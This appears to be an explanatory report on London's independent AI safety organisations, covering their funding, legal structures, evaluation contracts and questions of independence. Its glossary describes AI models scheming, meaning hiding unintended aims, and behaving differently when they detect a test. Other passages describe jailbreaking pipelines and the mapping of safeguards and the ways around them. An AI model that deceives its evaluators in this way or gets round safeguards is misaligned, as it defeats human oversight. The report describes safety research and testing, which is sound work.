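# Independent AI safety companies and nonprofits founded in London

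## What London's independent AI safety organisations are

London's independent AI safety organisations are a loose group of companies and nonprofits that work outside AI developers, universities and the state to try to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. The oldest, the consultancy Faculty, was founded in 2014, and most of the others in 2019 or later. One advises wealthy donors, another drafts bills for legislators, and several sell tests of AI software to other companies.

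AI safety deals with two sorts of danger. People may misuse an AI system, for instance to develop a biological weapon or attack a computer network. A system may also do harm without being misused, by pursuing something its makers did not intend. British ministers have taken both seriously. Kyle (2025), writing as technology secretary to the chair of a parliamentary committee, named weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud as priorities and added that risks might come "from the models themselves".

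### Who counts

An organisation is independent if no AI developer, university or government owns or runs it. It may still take money from any of them, and this definition sets no limit on how much it relies on its clients. Google DeepMind was founded in London but does not qualify because it builds frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is not independent either, because it is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It tests leading models before and after their release, and has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding, according to its *About* page. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils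 Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

An organisation counts as founded in London if it first took shape there as a separate body, even if it later opened offices abroad. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, now has an office in San Francisco, and Built In's *ControlAI*, a recruitment profile of the campaign group, lists jobs in Washington as well as London. London branches of foreign groups do not count, which excludes MATS, a training programme for safety researchers that has its roots in Berkeley and has run regular cohorts in London.

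The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is harder to classify. Allan Dafoe founded it in 2018 inside the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In 2021 Dafoe took a senior post at DeepMind, the university ruled out a dual appointment, and GovAI became an independent nonprofit. It opened a London office in June 2025, which it announced as a move from Oxford. GovAI is therefore independent and in London, but because it was founded in Oxford, it belongs with the related organisations outside the group.

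A similar problem arises with the Center on Long-term Risk, which falls just outside this group. The legal entity is a fairly new British charity, but the organisation is older and began abroad. Its founders created the charity to take over a research project from the Effective Altruism Foundation, a Swiss nonprofit, and the transfer took place in 2021–22. The Swiss foundation was still collecting donations for it in 2024, according to the charity's *Trustees’ report* (2024).

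The Ada Lovelace Institute's independence and London origin are undisputed, and *AI in the UK Industry Landscape 2021*, a directory, dates it to 2018. It differs from the safety organisations because it studies the effects AI already has on society, such as unfair treatment by automated systems. The government has drawn much the same boundary around AISI, which Kyle wrote would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The boundary is convenient but imprecise, because some of London's commercial testers also work on present social effects when they audit recruitment software for discrimination. They count as safety organisations because their business is testing AI systems, a skill that safety work also needs.

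An organisation can also work on things other than AI safety. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank, also covers pandemics, and the grant adviser Longview Philanthropy runs a fund for nuclear weapons policy. Faculty sells a lot of AI work unrelated to safety. Limiting the group to specialists would exclude all three, along with most of the group's history before 2020.

### What they do, and when they began

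Faculty is a consultancy that clients pay to build or test AI systems. A few younger firms, including Advai, Holistic AI and Leap Laboratories, focus on testing, auditing or explaining such systems commercially. Apollo Research and the start-up Conjecture do technical research, running experiments on AI models and trying to design safer ones.

Other groups focus on people and institutions. Longview helps donors decide where to give. Its service for major donors, which includes grant recommendations and checks on recipients, is free, according to a profile on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective charity. CLTR researches policy and offers officials what its *About* page calls "extra hands". ControlAI campaigns by briefing politicians, drafting bills and making videos for the public. The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) provides shared office space for researchers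 and small organisations, many of them too new to run their own.

Fewer organisations campaign than do research, and some people in the field see this as a gap. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that teaches courses on AI safety, interviewed about 30 people, mostly about the British scene, and published its conclusion under the title *AI safety needs more public-facing advocacy*.

| Year | Organisation | Main activity |
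|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Faculty | AI consulting, including safety work |
| 2018 | Longview Philanthropy | Advice to donors |
| 2019 | Centre for Long-Term Resilience, at first called Alpenglow | Policy research |
| 2020 | Advai | Commercial testing |
| 2020 | Holistic AI | Commercial auditing |
| 2022 | Conjecture | Technical research |
| 2023 | ControlAI | Campaigning |
| 2023 | Apollo Research | Technical research and testing |
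| 2023 | Leap Laboratories | Explaining how AI models work |
| 2025 | London Initiative for Safe AI, on its registration as a charity | Shared offices and support |
| 2025 | Wiser Human | Research on controlling AI systems |
| 2026 | Apollo Research, refounded as a company | Research, testing and monitoring software |

Founding dates in this field can depend on which event is counted. CLTR's is the date its legal entity was incorporated, 11 November 2019, as listed in Endole's *Alpenglow Group Limited*, an entry in a commercial database of British companies. LISA opened before it joined the charity register on 14 January 2025, the date given in the Charity Commission's *SAFE AI LONDON LTD* entry. Wiser Human appeared in *Introducing 11 New AI Safety Organizations*, an incubator's list of start-ups, while its two founders were still deciding whether it should be for-profit.

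The field is also small, and organisations that are independent of governments and developers can still have ties to each other. Endole lists Richard Parr as an officer of both CLTR's company and Longview's British company.

### The vocabulary of testing

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Testers give the model a set of tasks, usually run it on them many times, and score the results. They measure what a model can do by trying to get its best performance; AISI, for example, studies how much AI systems can assist with cyber-attacks. The result is a lower bound, because a better prompt or better tools may improve the model's performance. Testers measure what a model tends to do by placing it in a situation where it could misbehave and watching whether it does. The model may recognise that it is being tested and act differently, a problem called evaluation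 awareness.

Red-teaming tests a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or misbehave, for example by coaxing a chatbot into giving instructions that its developer trained it to withhold. A successful attack proves that the system has a weakness, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that it has none, since a more patient or inventive attacker might have succeeded.

Both methods test a model's behaviour. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network, the type of program behind modern AI, when it produces an answer. The network calculates with billions of numbers set by training rather than by a programmer. Researchers look for patterns in those numbers that match something recognisable, such as a concept or a step in reasoning. If the method worked reliably, it could identify a model that behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested.

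AI assurance means paid checking of AI systems against stated requirements, through audits, tests or certification. A bank might commission an audit of a model that scores loan applications before relying on it. The customer usually wants evidence for a regulator, a board or a buyer, and the requirements are set before testing begins. Research on frontier models is less clearly defined, because there is often no agreement yet on what counts as a safe result.

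An AI model is scheming when it pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend and hides that it is doing so. A model that makes a mistake or openly refuses an instruction is therefore not scheming. According to Apollo Research's *About Apollo*, scheming has been central to the organisation's work since its first year. Evaluation awareness worries testers so much because a scheming model would have a reason to behave well whenever it suspected a test.

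Superintelligence is AI that would far exceed human ability across nearly all tasks. ControlAI's *About Us* page argues that building it would put humanity at risk of extinction, because nobody knows how to control AI vastly more powerful than people. ControlAI wants an international ban on developing superintelligence but would allow narrower AI applications to continue. Its argument holds only if control is still unsolved when such systems arrive. A ban would also need a legal test to tell prohibited systems from permitted ones, and "far exceeds human ability" is too vague for that.

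### Two large funders

Much of the philanthropic money comes from two American-linked sources. Coefficient Giving (2025), called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has directed more than $4 billion in gifts from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, across all its causes. It has funded AI safety since 2015 and gave Longview early support for its running costs.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grantmaking for Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to create Skype. Its evaluators estimate how much good each further dollar would do at each applicant, Tallinn decides how much weight to give each evaluator, and software turns these estimates and weights into proposed grants. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* reports $34.33 million in recommended grants for 2025. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* shows that about 86% of this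 went to AI. For 2026, the fund expected to distribute between $20 million and $40 million.

### Legal forms

An organisation's legal form determines which money it can accept and how freely it can campaign. CLTR, ControlAI and Longview's British arm are companies limited by guarantee. Such a company has no shares to sell to investors, so it relies on grants, gifts and fees. Its members promise a small sum, often £1, towards its debts if it closes. Unless it is also a charity, it can campaign as freely as any other business, within the general laws on lobbying and elections.

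In England and Wales, a company can also be a charity. Open Charities' *SAFE AI LONDON LTD* lists LISA as a "charitable company". Charities get tax relief, including a scheme for reclaiming tax on British donors' gifts. In exchange, all their purposes must be charitable and serve the public. A charity may campaign for a change in the law that would further its purposes, but changing the law can't itself be one of them. It also may not support a political party. The Open Charities entry lists research, education and contributions to public debate among LISA's founding objects, which are well within these limits. An organisation set up to get superintelligence banned would find it much harder to qualify as a charity.

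Two of the London groups faced a similar choice under American tax law and chose differently. Longview has a sister organisation in the United States under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Organisational Structure* page. American donors can deduct gifts to such an organisation from their taxable income, but it can do only limited lobbying and must stay out of elections. ControlAI chose section 501(c)(4), which allows unlimited lobbying for its cause but gives donors no such deduction. These choices suit the groups' work, since Longview deals with people who are about to give away large sums and ControlAI deals with legislators.

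A new group can postpone choosing a legal form by becoming a fiscally sponsored project. An established charity, the fiscal sponsor, legally hosts the project, receives its grants and employs its staff. *Announcing Apollo Research*, the group's 2023 launch notice, describes a team of eight sponsored by Rethink Priorities, an American research charity. According to Apollo's donation page, donors gave to Rethink Priorities, which assigned all of the money to Apollo, and Americans could deduct their gifts from their taxable income. Fiscal sponsorship lets a team start work within weeks, but the project must follow the sponsor's limits on lobbying, and investors can't buy a stake in it.

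Established organisations can also receive grants through charities. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $565,000 for CLTR and named Founders Pledge, Inc., an American charity, to receive the money on CLTR's behalf.

Conjecture is an ordinary commercial company with shares. Endole's *Conjecture Ltd* entry lists one director, its chief executive Connor Leahy. Such a company can sell shares to investors, who may put in a large sum long before it has customers. It can also campaign as it likes. However, its donors get no tax relief, and English law obliges directors to promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders, which may conflict with doing safety work that earns nothing.

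The public benefit corporation (PBC), an American legal form, is meant to ease that conflict. It can sell shares, but its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. AI developers use it too. *OpenAI's new structure* quotes OpenAI's plan to turn its business into a PBC with the company's mission as the stated purpose. Apollo left its fiscal sponsor to become a PBC in January 2026 and raised money from investors, though Apollo Research (2026) expected philanthropy to keep funding part of its governance work and some of its research. It is unclear how much protection the form gives. Delaware's statute, the best-known version, does not specify how much weight directors must give the public purpose, and only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over a failure to balance that purpose with returns.

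## Faculty: a consultancy that sells safety work

Faculty began in 2014 as ASI Data Science and changed its name in 2019. The consulting multinational Accenture bought it in March 2026. Besides safety work, Faculty sells advice on AI strategy and designs and builds AI systems (Accenture, 2026). Its main software product, Frontier, links a client's data, AI models and business processes to help managers make decisions. Despite the product's name, Faculty doesn't build frontier models. The Guardian report *AI firm with government ties is developing military drone tech* (Jolly, 2025) described Faculty's business as reselling other companies' models, notably OpenAI's, and advising on their use.

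Faculty raised about £40 million from investors, including £30 million from the Apax Digital Fund in 2021, according to Tech.eu's *UK AI firm Faculty to be acquired by consulting giant Accenture*. It lost £4.4 million on sales of £32 million in the year to March 2024, according to *British AI startup with government ties is developing tech for military drones* (2025), Rainbow Radio's reprint of the Guardian report. Faculty had more than 400 staff by the time of the sale.

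The British state was a large customer. By January 2025 government disclosures showed contracts with Faculty worth at least £26.6 million, including work for the NHS and the departments for health, education and culture. Faculty's best-known project for the state is the NHS Early Warning System, which it built during the Covid-19 pandemic to forecast patient demand. NHS Gold Command, which ran the health service's emergency response, used it every day, according to Computer Weekly's *Accenture acquires UK AI firm linked to Vote Leave campaign*. The forecasts helped managers decide where to send critical care resources. Faculty also helped the government develop AI that could handle lesson plans and mark homework.

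### Work for AISI

AISI's contracts are the best-documented part of Faculty's safety work. Three of them appear on the government's procurement sites and total about £1.84 million, or 7% of the £26.6 million.

The earliest contract predates AISI. On 5 September 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce, the government team that became AISI two months later, agreed to pay Faculty £487,325 before tax for research services. Officials held no competition. They justified this in the Find Tender notice *AI Safety Research Services* by stating that only Faculty could supply the services "owing to technical reasons". The notice links the work to "a unique capability Faculty have" but doesn't describe that capability, so outsiders can't tell whether another firm could have done the job.

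The largest contract, worth £1,054,475, ran for three months from January 2024 and also went to Faculty by direct award. Its entry on Contracts Finder (2024) lists four subjects:

- **Multimodal models.** These handle images or sound as well as text.
- **A "jailbreaking pipeline".** A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what it would normally refuse. The pipeline was presumably software for producing and trying such prompts in bulk.
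- **Spear-phishing.** A fraudster writes to a particular person, using details about them to win their trust. Language models could make this cheap to do to thousands of people.
- **"Bio data obfuscation".** The entry has no explanation of this phrase. It could mean disguising dangerous biological information so that a model's filters miss it, or keeping such information away from the model.

In November 2024 AISI hired Faculty again, for £298,630 over four and a half months, this time through a system of pre-approved suppliers. AISI was writing threat models, which are accounts of how an attacker might get past an AI system's defences and what harm could follow. According to the notice on Contracts Finder (2024), the threat models concerned the use of language models for crime, and Faculty would map the defences, and the ways around them, for selected closed-source systems, whose developers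 keep the underlying model private. BidStats' *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* (2024), a listing of the same contract, adds that Faculty would help AISI classify types of safeguard and attack. The Guardian report, as Rainbow Radio reprinted it, instead described Faculty's job as a survey of how people use language models for crime.

Contract notices describe the work ordered but don't include the findings. Without those, outsiders can't judge whether the work was worth £1.84 million or led any developer to fix anything. There is a good reason to keep some findings secret, though, because details of a commercial model's weak points would help anyone who wanted to misuse it.

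### Work for AI developers

Faculty also tests models for the companies that make them. Its clients include OpenAI and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Tech.eu reports that Faculty checks the safety of their models before release. The Guardian report identified one such model, OpenAI's o1, which was released in 2024 and reasons at length before it answers. The report gave no fee or findings for that test, and Faculty did not tell the newspaper which companies' models it had tested.

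Developers have also supported Faculty's research less directly, through the AI Safety Fund, which belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. The fund gave Faculty a grant for "Automated Red-Teaming for Biosecurity Risks". Automated red-teaming uses software to write attacks, typically a language model that tries many prompts on another model and builds on those that come closest to working. This is faster than having experts write each prompt, but someone still has to check whether the biology in a "successful" answer would work. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* gives a total of more than $5 million for 11 grantees, or about $450,000 each on average, but doesn't list Faculty's share.

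### Criticism of the client list

The oldest complaint about Faculty concerns its political connections. The company analysed data for Vote Leave, the official campaign for Brexit in the 2016 referendum. Dominic Cummings, who directed that campaign and later became Boris Johnson's chief adviser, gave Faculty government work during the pandemic. He also included Marc Warner, Faculty's co-founder and chief executive, in meetings of the government's scientific advisory panel.

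Faculty got two safety contracts without competition, which was bound to look suspicious given that history, but the dates make favouritism a less convincing explanation. Cummings had left government almost three years before the first contract, and AISI hired Faculty for the safeguards work in autumn 2024, after Labour had replaced the Conservatives.

In January 2025 the Guardian reported that Faculty was also working on military drones. Hadean, a British start-up, had announced that the two companies were working together on identifying subjects, tracking moving objects and exploring swarms of autonomous drones. The newspaper understood that this work did not include weapons targeting. Faculty would not say whether it was working on drones that could use lethal force, citing confidentiality agreements.

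A Faculty spokesperson replied that the company helped its defence partners create "safer, more robust solutions" and followed the Ministry of Defence's ethical guidelines on AI. The spokesperson said governments and developers trusted Faculty because of its decade of safety work, including work against terrorism and child sexual abuse. Van der Lem, a Faculty executive, was less defensive in an interview with Sifted, a news site about European start-ups: "Lots of people got in touch and treated it as an advert."

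Faculty's drone work may be morally objectionable, but it creates little conflict of interest, because a contract with Hadean gives Faculty no reason to assess a chatbot leniently. Its business with OpenAI is harder to defend. Faculty resold OpenAI's models, tested at least one of them before release, and studied the defences of closed models for AISI. The contract notice does not name those models, but if they included OpenAI's, Faculty was assessing its own supplier for the government.

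The government answered that Faculty was "not conflicted through the development of their own model". That addresses the risk of a company evaluating its own models, but not the risk of it having a commercial interest in another company's. Natalie Bennett, a Green member of the House of Lords, complained that Faculty was acting as both poacher and gamekeeper. Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at the University of Bristol, asked how Faculty avoided using what it learned at AISI to benefit its other business. Faculty could benefit in this way even if every test were honest, because knowing how several developers protect their models would be valuable to a consultancy that sells AI safety advice.

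None of these critics offered evidence that Faculty had softened a finding. Such evidence would be hard to get while the findings stay private.

### The sale to Accenture

Accenture, which has about 784,000 staff, announced on 6 January 2026 that it would buy Faculty. Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026) called Faculty a rival to Palantir, an American company that sells data software to governments and armed forces.

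The companies did not disclose the terms. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Accenture To Buy UK AI Group Faculty In Billion Dollar Deal* put the value at about $1 billion, which would be roughly 25 times Faculty's sales in the year to March 2024. Sales may have grown a lot since then, but the price still suggests that Accenture was paying largely for the staff and future business.

The purchase closed on 16 March 2026. Warner became Accenture's chief technology officer and joined its global management committee, while remaining Faculty's chief executive. The two companies had worked together since 2023, when Accenture became the preferred partner for installing Frontier. Accenture talked about the deal mostly in terms of helping clients adopt AI, but ITPro's *Accenture acquires Faculty, poaches CEO in bid to drive client AI adoption* reported that Warner meant to keep working on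 safety.

Faculty's safety work had become much more prominent by 18 September 2026, when Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty would lead an evaluation programme inside Anthropic. The programme covers red-teaming, tests of safeguards and alignment assessments, which examine whether a model pursues the aims its developer intended.

Outside testers often get a nearly finished model for a limited time. Embedded evaluators have access comparable to an employee's, so they can watch a model being trained, follow the decisions about its release and question the people who make them. They can also check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, which testing a model's behaviour cannot establish. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Either sum is several hundred times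 the value of Faculty's three AISI contracts.

### Independence before and after

Accenture does not develop frontier models, so Faculty's ownership is still independent of the companies that do. But Faculty's new parent has large commercial ties to the developer it evaluates. In December 2025, a month before the purchase became public, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture also had the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A harsh report from Faculty could therefore embarrass its parent company as well as Anthropic.

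Anthropic also pays for the evaluation directly. It acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better, but said neither was available yet. There were also no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter that proposed some conditions for evaluators. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators to have no other significant business with the developer. Accenture does not meet that condition at Anthropic. Faculty might not have met it at OpenAI before the sale either, depending on how much Faculty earned from reselling OpenAI's models.

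Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in the developer or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture does better on financial dependence than a small nonprofit might, because it is large enough that it could survive losing Anthropic's business. A small nonprofit might need a developer's evaluation fees to survive, even if it has no other dealings with that developer. Accenture's size protects Faculty from that pressure, but it doesn't reduce Accenture's interest in staying on good terms with a partner.

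When a developer uses several evaluators, the others are more likely to catch a problem that one overlooks. By October 2026 Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and has agreed to publish the results of its risk assessments. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four embedded assessors, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Faculty was not among them, although it had tested OpenAI's models and sold them to its clients.

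## Longview Philanthropy: advising donors on AI grants

Longview Philanthropy advises major donors free of charge. Natalie Cargill founded it in 2018 after working as a barrister in London, according to her Longview staff profile, *Natalie Cargill*. Simran Dhaliwal, a former Goldman Sachs analyst, is now chief executive. Longview lists 35 current staff, ten of whom work in its AI programme under Michael Aird. The AI team had two members in early 2025.

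Longview's presence in the United States has also grown considerably. CharityJob's undated employer profile, *Longview Philanthropy*, places most of the team in the London office. Longview Philanthropy's *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future* now lists offices in London, Washington and San Francisco, and additional staff in New York. The staff list gives no locations, so it is unclear how many people still work in London.

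Longview's legal structure has also changed. It set up its present British company in October 2022, with a registered office in Shoreditch, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for LONGVIEW INC. LTD (14444004)*. That company and Longview's American charity used to be separate bodies working together under one name. The American charity now owns the British company, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Organizational Structure*. The change probably came in 2026, because Longview Philanthropy's *Contact* page, marked with that year, still described two separate entities.

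### From donor to grant

Longview's main clients give more than $1 million a year. It meets them through introductions and invitation-only events, and often has to teach them about AI, pandemics or nuclear weapons before it can discuss grants. In 2025 it added a simpler service for people who give over $100,000 a year and already accept the case for AI safety work. Longview Philanthropy's *Longview is now offering AI grant recommendations to donors* describes sessions for a group of finance professionals and for employees of a technology company, and includes a request for introductions to other potential donors.

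Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking* page explains how the organisation chooses projects. Staff first look for problems that would matter a lot if solved, that money could help with quickly, and that other funders neglect. They then draw up a longlist of projects with the help of outside experts and investigate the best ones in two stages.

In the first stage, staff consider the likely effects of a grant, the abilities of the people who would receive it, and the ways it could fail or do harm. They also ask what would happen if Longview didn't recommend the grant. If another funder would pay for the project anyway, Longview's money may change very little. In the second stage, they settle the open questions and the budget, and make concrete predictions. Longview recommends the grant if at least two team members consider it exceptional.

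The donor receives a written report with the reasons for the grant, the strongest argument against it, numerical predictions and a plan for tracking progress. If the donor agrees, Longview checks the recipient's governance and registration. The donor then pays the recipient directly, or Longview pays from one of its pooled funds, which combine several donors' money. Staff check in with the recipient afterwards and investigate again before renewing a grant.

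Giving What We Can, a group that encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, evaluated Longview's public fund in *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023). It disclosed a conflict of interest, because it had started the fund and written the fund's reports. But Townsend had access to internal documents that outsiders don't see, including the reasoning behind six past grants or investigations. The evaluation was favourable, though some investigations were much less thorough than others.

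The main weakness was the follow-up. Predictions were optional, and Longview checked their accuracy only when it considered renewing a grant. That is a poor way to learn from mistakes, because disappointing projects are probably the least likely to come up for renewal. In one older case, Townsend could check the predictions against public information, and the recipient had done at least as well as Longview expected.

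Longview can give free advice because other donors pay its running costs. The largest known contributor is Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. It made four early grants totaling about $4 million, according to its *Longview Philanthropy — General Support*. *Longview Philanthropy — General Support (October 2024)* reports that it recommended another $15.2 million that month. Its later list, *Longview Philanthropy*, puts that grant at almost $16 million, for a total of about $20 million toward running costs.

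### The money and the funds

By mid-November 2025, Longview Philanthropy had directed more than $50 million that year to more than 50 projects, but it did not break the total down by cause. Its largest known AI fund, the Frontier AI Fund, raised $20 million and paid out $11.1 million to 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025, according to Longview's *Frontier AI Fund* page. Organisations received an average of about $617,000 each, for work ranging from engineering to advocacy.

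A later version of Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* page omits the sums, and Longview offers the report on the fund's grants to potential donors of more than $100,000. Longview argues that private reporting lets it support confidential or unusually risky projects. Some of this secrecy is justified, for example when a grant pays for work on security weaknesses, but it also prevents outsiders from judging the fund's choices.

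Longview has a separate private fund for digital minds, a subject few funders support. The fund supports research on whether AI systems could be conscious and what people would owe them if they were. *Longview Digital Minds*, a third-party listing for 2026, advertises project grants of up to $2 million and research fellowships of $55,000 to $150,000 a year.

One commenter on Longview Philanthropy's 2025 fundraising post endorsed its Frontier AI Fund but expected its digital minds fund to attract people to near-term questions, such as whether today's AI systems are conscious. The commenter cared more about which minds a civilisation might create in the very long run. The digital minds fund's manager shared that long-run goal but argued that broader research and recruitment were among the best ways to reach it. They disagree partly about whether researchers who start with near-term questions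 would later move to the long-run ones, and there is little evidence on that yet.

Until 2026 Longview also ran a fund that anyone could give to. It launched in August 2022 as the Longtermism Fund and later became the Emerging Challenges Fund, which covered AI, biological threats and nuclear weapons. In 2025 it received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors, an average of about $690 each. Each project was judged on two extra criteria: a wide range of donors should be able to understand the case for it, and it should benefit from having many backers. Projects often but not always met the second.

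Longview is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, which has granted more than $3.5 million. On the fund's page, Longview explains that a public fund needs sustained attention and that it is better suited to advising major donors. The final grant round includes donations that were already in progress and arrived by 30 September 2026. The decision makes sense financially, since the fund's 2025 donations equalled only about 3% of the money Longview directed that year, but it ends the part of Longview's grantmaking that the public could follow most easily.

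### One grant, from reasons to result

In 2023 the Emerging Challenges Fund gave $110,000 to a new interpretability laboratory at Harvard University. In its published reasoning, which survives in Granted AI's *Emerging Challenges Fund* listing, Longview began with the problem that almost nobody can explain why the most powerful AI models make the decisions they do. This makes the models unpredictable and hard to align with human values. The Harvard researchers planned to locate specific concepts and facts inside a neural network. If this worked reliably, a developer might be able to compare a model's statements with what it internally represents as true.

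A year later, Longview summarised the result on the EA Forum as "Investigated LLMs’ beliefs and guardrails". Guardrails are safeguards meant to stop large language models (LLMs) from giving harmful answers. The summary suggests that the laboratory did roughly the work it had promised, but it only describes a research topic. It doesn't show that the research made any model safer or that Harvard would have done less of it without the grant.

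Those are hard to show for any basic research, and a useful finding might take years to reach a developer. Still, Longview asks its staff whether each grant has made the world better, and how. A donor would need that answer for the Harvard grant to know whether the $110,000 was well spent.

### How much goes to London

The public fund's lists for 2023 and 2024 are detailed enough for a rough count. These are the grants that clearly concerned AI:

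| Recipient | Year | Amount | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 2023 | $220,000 | United States |
| Harvard University | 2023 | $110,000 | United States |
| FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit | 2023 | $100,000 | United States |
| Six civil society organisations | 2024 | $733,000 | European Union |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technical experts in government | 2024 | $150,000 | United States |
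| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | 2024 | $150,000 | London |

London therefore received about 10% of the $1.46 million, American organisations about 40%, and the European groups half. The London share is slightly too high, because the grant to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience also covered biosecurity. These figures also leave out $50,000 for unofficial US-China talks, which may have dealt partly with AI.

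The American charity's tax filings show much larger sums, according to Kindora's *Longview Philanthropy USA Inc*, an entry in a database for grant seekers. The latest list includes $1.6 million for Horizon, $1.3 million for the think tank RAND and about $1.05 million for the training programme MATS. In total, about $5.5 million went to eight recipients that work at least partly on AI. Kindora labels these grants 2026, but they were probably made in 2025, because the grants it labels 2025 are dated 2024 in another database, Impala's *LONGVIEW PHILANTHROPY USA INC*.

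Every recipient on the list has an American address, but London organisations may still have received grants, because American charities report foreign grants in a separate part of their tax return. Grants to American organisations can also fund work abroad. Three on the previous year's list, worth about $289,000 together, were for work on AI governance in Europe.

The latest list also includes $403,983 to Rethink Priorities for "research and related work on AI systems". Rethink Priorities was Apollo Research's fiscal sponsor until January 2026, so some of this money may have been for Apollo or another project that Rethink Priorities hosted. Even if Apollo received all of it, that would be only about 7% of the $5.5 million. Longview's disclosures so far suggest that it sends far more AI money to American organisations than to London ones, though the private fund's grants could change the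 proportions.

### Does Longview make the field more independent?

When one funder supplies much of a field's money, a change in its priorities can close organisations that were doing good work. Applicants may also shape their plans to suit that funder, and officials may distrust a policy group that depends on one family's money. An adviser that brings in many other donors could reduce all these problems.

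Longview applied this argument to the six European organisations, which the European Union had invited to help draft a code of practice under its AI Act. Longview wanted them to have varied funding so that they would be credibly independent of any single interest group. A policy group supported by Longview's public fund could tell officials that some of its money came from a fund with more than 2,000 donors. The fund could also pay the organisations quickly.

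However, Longview relies on Coefficient, the field's largest funder, for much of its own funding. Besides the $20 million for running costs, Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, gave Longview €720,000 for a project on AI policy with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. If Coefficient withdrew, Longview would have to find other backers, charge for its advice or shrink. This gives Longview a reason to stay on good terms with Coefficient, although the donors Longview advises still make their own decisions.

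Longview and Coefficient also fund some of the same organisations, but at very different scales. FAR.AI received $100,000 from Longview's public fund in 2023. In 2025 Coefficient recommended $28.7 million for it over three years, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*. Longview's grant is about 1% of the yearly average Coefficient recommended, far too little to keep FAR.AI running if Coefficient stopped funding it.

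Coefficient may also give less to an organisation when Longview gives more. Giving What We Can's *Longview Philanthropy* page warned donors that major funders would often react this way to the public fund's grants. Suppose an organisation needs $1 million and Coefficient would have paid all of it. If Longview's donors contribute $200,000, Coefficient can pay $800,000 instead. The organisation has no more money than before, but it depends less on one funder. Coefficient can spend the $200,000 it saved on its own priorities.

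Shared views are harder to measure. Townsend found signs that Longview exchanged its reasoning with other funders and sometimes agreed with them on how much each would give. This avoids waste and stops funders from each waiting for the other to pay. But it also makes them more likely to reject the same unusual project for the same reason. Longview tries to counter this by looking for projects that the largest donors are unlikely to fund fully, including advocacy on American policy.

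There is less evidence that Longview and Coefficient share staff. Longview's advisory board consists of an investor, the president of another foundation and a manager at the Giving Pledge, a campaign that asks billionaires to give away most of their wealth. None is listed as holding a post at Coefficient.

Longview therefore seems to add more financial than intellectual independence. An organisation might find new donors through Longview if Coefficient drops it for reasons unrelated to its quality, such as a change in budget, but it has a worse chance if Coefficient drops it because it thinks the work is useless, since Longview's staff may well agree. The closure of the public fund also slightly weakens the case that Longview adds independence, because policy groups will lose a source of money backed by thousands of small donors, and the private funds report only to their own donors.

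## The Centre for Long-Term Resilience: policy advice to Whitehall

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) was the only London organisation to receive an AI grant from Longview's public fund in 2023 or 2024. The think tank wants governments to prepare for extreme risks, rare events that could devastate lives and economies worldwide. It works on AI and biological threats. It also counts nuclear war and extreme climate change as extreme risks, but leaves them to others for now.

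Its founders, Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther, had both worked in government. Mercer, a lawyer by training, had headed external affairs and written speeches at the Department for International Development, according to a profile by CSER, a University of Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. Before that he helped run a public affairs consultancy. Dannreuther had worked in seven departments, most recently as a strategy consultant at the Cabinet Office, according to her CSER profile.

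The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Our Team* page listed 11 staff in May 2024, with Mercer as chief executive. The founders also held two of the four board seats, so outsiders did not have a majority on the board that supervised the executives. Three staff worked on AI policy, two on biosecurity and one on how government manages risk. Jess Whittlestone was head of AI policy at the time. GovAI's *Hamish Hobbs* page lists Hobbs as the centre's director of AI policy.

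Most of CLTR's traceable funding comes from philanthropy. According to its EA Forum profile, by June 2022 it had received more than $2.8 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and over £1 million from an unnamed private foundation. Open Philanthropy later recommended £4 million over three years and offered to match up to £3 million that CLTR raised elsewhere. The offer gave CLTR a reason to find other donors, but even if it raised the full £3 million, Open Philanthropy would supply £7 million of the resulting £10 million.

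### How it works on government

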